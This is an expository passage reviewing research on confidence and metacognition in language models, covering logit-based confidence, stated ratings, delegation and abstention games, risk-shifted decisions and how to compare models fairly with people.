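The experimenter reads a language model's token probabilities directly instead of asking the model how confident it is, and in a two-choice task the same probabilities determine the answer. A simple program could classify film reviews by adding up the positive and negative words, answering according to the total and converting the total into a probability. If the totals for positive and negative reviews follow normal curves with equal spread, the program's M-ratio will be 1, but few people would say that it monitors itself. A ratio near 1 from a language model's token probabilities may likewise show only that the answer and the confidence came from the same numbers.

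In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference between two answers' logits behaves like graded evidence about the task or like a looser preference for one answer. One task, given to models that accept images, was to identify which of two patches had the higher contrast. The researchers set the size of the contrast difference and randomly varied irrelevant features, such as visual noise and position. Because identical images give identical logits, this variation took the place of the noise in an animal's senses.

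The first comparison was between images with the same contrast difference, much as in the animal experiments. Answers with a larger logit difference were still more likely to be correct. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the contrast difference predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the logit difference with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926.

Their stricter test examined confidence on wrong answers. If confidence reflects the evidence behind an answer, then as the task gets easier, confidence should rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones. Suppose the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 and the answer is wrong when the evidence falls below zero. The average distance of the evidence from zero is then as follows.

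| Mean of the evidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard) | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 (easy) | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Errors on easy images are rare. They happen when irrelevant features push the evidence just past the boundary, so the evidence for the wrong answer is close to zero. Qwen's logits followed this pattern on the contrast task, with a slope of 8.08 for right answers and −1.11 for wrong ones. Three other models mostly did the same, although Gemma 3 12B's confidence in wrong answers stayed flat on the contrast task.

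The pattern also appeared when Qwen compared the populations of 50,000 pairs of cities. It was right only 61.8% of the time, so the true population ratio poorly predicted its answers, but its logits still separated right answers from wrong ones among pairs with similar ratios.

The results were less clear for questions about blurred pictures of simple objects. Using the logit difference as well as the amount of blur improved predictions of correctness, but confidence in wrong answers never fell as the pictures got clearer, and in one case it rose. Kumaran and colleagues call this unresolved because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so nobody knows what pattern to expect. That is a fair defence, but it means the strict test can support the theory on simple tasks without being able to refute it on complicated ones.

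The image experiments suggest that confidence reflects more than how hard the question is. They don't establish self-monitoring, because the word-counting program would pass both tests too. Its errors on clear reviews would also lie close to the boundary.

### Where written ratings come from

A rating that the model writes is a separate output from its answer, so it could in principle express a judgement about the answer, but it could also be a habit of wording. Xiong and colleagues noted that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and suggested that models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. The rating might also depend on the question's wording, so that a question beginning "What is the capital of" could get a 95 whatever the model answers.

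Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues looked inside Gemma 3 27B for the source of its confidence ratings, mainly using trivia questions. The model rated its answer with a phrase, without reasoning first. The request for a rating came after the answer in the prompt. Because the model processes text from left to right, its computations at the end of the answer could not depend on that request.

In one experiment, researchers took the hidden state at the line break after a low-confidence answer and used it to replace the state at the same position after a high-confidence answer. The confidence rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping states between two high-confidence answers had much less effect. The model therefore seems to compute an assessment as it finishes the answer and use it later for the rating.

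They also blocked the connections through which the model could draw on earlier text while producing the rating. With a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, cutting the connection to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a control position. Cutting the connections to the question and the answer changed no more ratings than the control did. But about four in five ratings stayed the same without the connection to the line break, so the stored assessment must also reach the rating by other routes, or other processes must help produce the rating.

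The most relevant result for the question-difficulty explanation comes from just before the answer, when the model has processed the whole question and could already have estimated its difficulty. A probe at that point explained about 20% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 75% after the answer, and changing the model's state at that point had no effect on the rating. This suggests that the ratings depend on the answer as well as the question, but it isn't decisive because the model could also estimate the question's difficulty after answering.

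Kumaran and colleagues argue that the ratings reflect more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the hidden state after the answer explained 38%. They describe the ratings as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

However, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the length-normalised log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Whatever else goes into the ratings didn't make them better overall. It may be real evidence about correctness mixed with noise, or it may be cues such as the topic. To help distinguish these possibilities, one could check whether the ratings predict correctness among answers with similar log-probabilities, and then add a classifier that sees only the question.

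### Choices that depend on confidence

A model can produce impressive confidence ratings by imitation, so Ackerman's tests measure what models do instead. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's correct answers by either answering a question itself or passing it to a teammate. The prompt includes a record of earlier questions that shows how good the teammate is (50 questions, according to Ackerman's 2026 conference poster).

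Ackerman had already tested 17 models on the same questions, which were hard science problems and obscure facts. He calculated how strongly a model's correctness on that earlier test predicted its decision to answer, controlling for the topic, the length of the question and other visible signs of difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. This is close to a question-only control, but it removes only the effects of the cues he thought to include.

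The remaining correlation reached 0.3 at most, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. Correctness is a noisy stand-in for an internal signal, so Ackerman also used the entropy of the token probabilities from the earlier test. Entropy is low when one option dominates. Its correlation with delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Visible cues often predicted delegation as well as or better than these signals, even when the cues were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

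Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better member alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual questions. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and newer models tended to do better, so these figures may understate what current models can do. Ackerman accepts that training may have taught some models which kinds of questions they are good at.

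His Second Chance Game is harder to explain that way. The model sees a question again without its earlier answer, is told that answer was wrong, and must choose a different one. In the control version, the prompt says instead that the earlier answer was lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as perfect knowledge of their first answers would allow. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check against simpler strategies on both sets of questions. A control with a second model would still be useful, because if a different model avoided GPT-4o's first answers equally often, avoiding the most obvious option would be enough to explain the result.

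Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied when models decline to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions, then saw them again with a fifth option to abstain. Its token-probability confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second. This effect was about ten times as large as the effect of question difficulty, the availability of relevant text or any of ten features derived from the question's wording. The wording features were chosen to summarise the questions in general, and a classifier trained on GPT-4o's own errors would have been a stronger baseline.

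The model also made poor use of its confidence when deciding which questions to answer. It abstained on 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence. If that confidence were normally distributed among both correct and wrong answers, keeping the same number of answers, but only the most confident ones, would have given an accuracy of about 94%.

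To test for a causal effect, the researchers added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they added the low-confidence direction most strongly, and 7.0% of the time when they added the high-confidence direction most strongly. But they had found these directions by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions where it only barely did. Adding a direction built from that preference would be expected to change how often the model abstains. The experiment therefore shows that the researchers can control the decision to abstain from inside the model, but it is weaker evidence that they did so by changing the model's confidence in its answer.

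### Answers that shift with the risk

Servajean and Servajean's risk experiments don't use confidence ratings. The table shows how much the type-1 criterion, c, shifted between a warning that one answer was risky and a warning that the other was.

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1.56 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Speech or writing | 2.21 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Missing word | 2.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

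All nine shifts are toward caution. A model could produce such a shift by avoiding the risky answer at random, but that would also lower its d'. An unbiased model with a d' of 2.31, like GPT-5's on the speech-or-writing task, would have to change about 60% of its risky answers at random to reach a c of 1.0, and its d' would fall to about 1.3. The d' for GPT-5 changed by only 18% on that task, so the model must have changed mainly the answers with weaker evidence. The missing-word task is less clear, because one warning changed GPT-5's d' much more there. If d' fell, much of the shift could have come from avoiding the risky answer at random.

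The risk experiments therefore provide some evidence of control, the half of metacognition that a type-2 score does not measure. Control and efficiency seem to be different abilities, since Mistral's M-ratio on the sentiment task was slightly higher than GPT-5's, but its criterion moved only a third as far.

### Comparing models with people

Liu and colleagues describe a divided field. They cite Ackerman among those who find behaviour that resembles metacognition. They cite Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), who tested models' confidence judgements in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, among those who conclude that these judgements are still far from effective. Steyvers and Peters (2025) argue that important differences from people remain, including how far feedback and training improve metacognition and whether the skill carries over from one subject to another. These positions are partly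 compatible because Ackerman asks whether any usable signal exists, and a weak signal is enough for a positive answer.

Published M-ratios for people and models are not directly comparable, because the people and the models did different tasks, at different levels of difficulty and with different confidence scales, and each of these differences can change the ratio. The typical M-ratio in Guggenmos's collection of human data was about 0.8, and the three models' ratios on the three language tasks ran from 0.65 to 0.90.

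A fair comparison between a model and people starts with the same items. New items are better, because the model may have seen a public test and its answers during training. If the model is much more accurate than the people, the researcher also needs a harder version for the model or an easier one for the people, so that both have a similar d'. Both should use the same confidence scale and the same procedure, giving the answer and the rating either together or one after the other.

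Session history matters too, because a person remembers earlier questions and settles into a way of using the confidence scale, while researchers often give a model each question in a new conversation. People and models should also get the same feedback, time limits and chance to reconsider.

Researchers should calculate each person's score separately before averaging. Suppose one person rates right answers 5 and wrong answers 4, and another rates right answers 2 and wrong answers 1. Each has an AUROC of 1. If both answered the same number of questions and got half of them right, pooling their ratings would give an AUROC of only 0.75, because the second person's right answers rank below the first person's wrong ones. A model with an AUROC of 0.85 would then score higher than the pooled group but lower than either person in it.

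Some supposed differences between models and people have not been tested in people. Ackerman found that models were no better at judging their knowledge of facts than at judging their ability to reason. He contrasts this with people, who seem, from introspection, to have a clearer sense of which facts they know. He suggests testing people on comparable tasks, but until someone does, the contrast is a conjecture.

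### What takes the place of the participant

In a human experiment, a sample of 30 people usually represents people in general, and the differences between them determine how uncertain the result is. An experiment with one model and 10,000 questions has no such sample of participants, and what replaces it depends on the claim being made.

| Claim | What has to vary |
|---|---|
| This model, with this prompt, would score similarly on other questions of this kind | Questions |
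| The score doesn't depend on how the researcher asks | Questions and prompts |
| The score is stable when the model samples its answers | Questions and repeated samples |
| Language models in general show the effect | Questions and models |

Kumaran and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for the link between Qwen's logits and its correctness on images of equal contrast difference. This result applies to further images of the same kind shown to the same model. Evidence about other models comes from three replications, all on Google models, which may have more in common than three models picked at random.

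The prompt can affect results as much as the questions do. In the abstention study, the researchers also told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level. The instruction that worked with GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%. They then generated 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that produced the most abstention when the required confidence was 100%. Their results for Gemma therefore describe its behaviour under an unusually effective prompt.

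More questions can't reduce uncertainty that comes from the prompt. Suppose a type-2 area has a standard error of 0.0135 from the choice of questions, as in the film reviews, and varies between equally sensible prompts with a standard deviation of 0.03. With P prompts and the same questions for each, the standard error is

√(0.0135² + 0.03² / P)

This is 0.033 with one prompt and 0.016 with ten. With one prompt and unlimited questions, it would still be 0.03.

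A researcher can compare one model with 100 people by treating the model as a single case and reporting where its score falls among theirs. If each person answered 200 questions, the model's score should also come from sets of 200, because scores from shorter tests vary more. A finding that the model scored higher than 70 of the 100 people would apply to that model with its prompt and settings. Claiming that language models have better metacognition than people would also require a sample of models.
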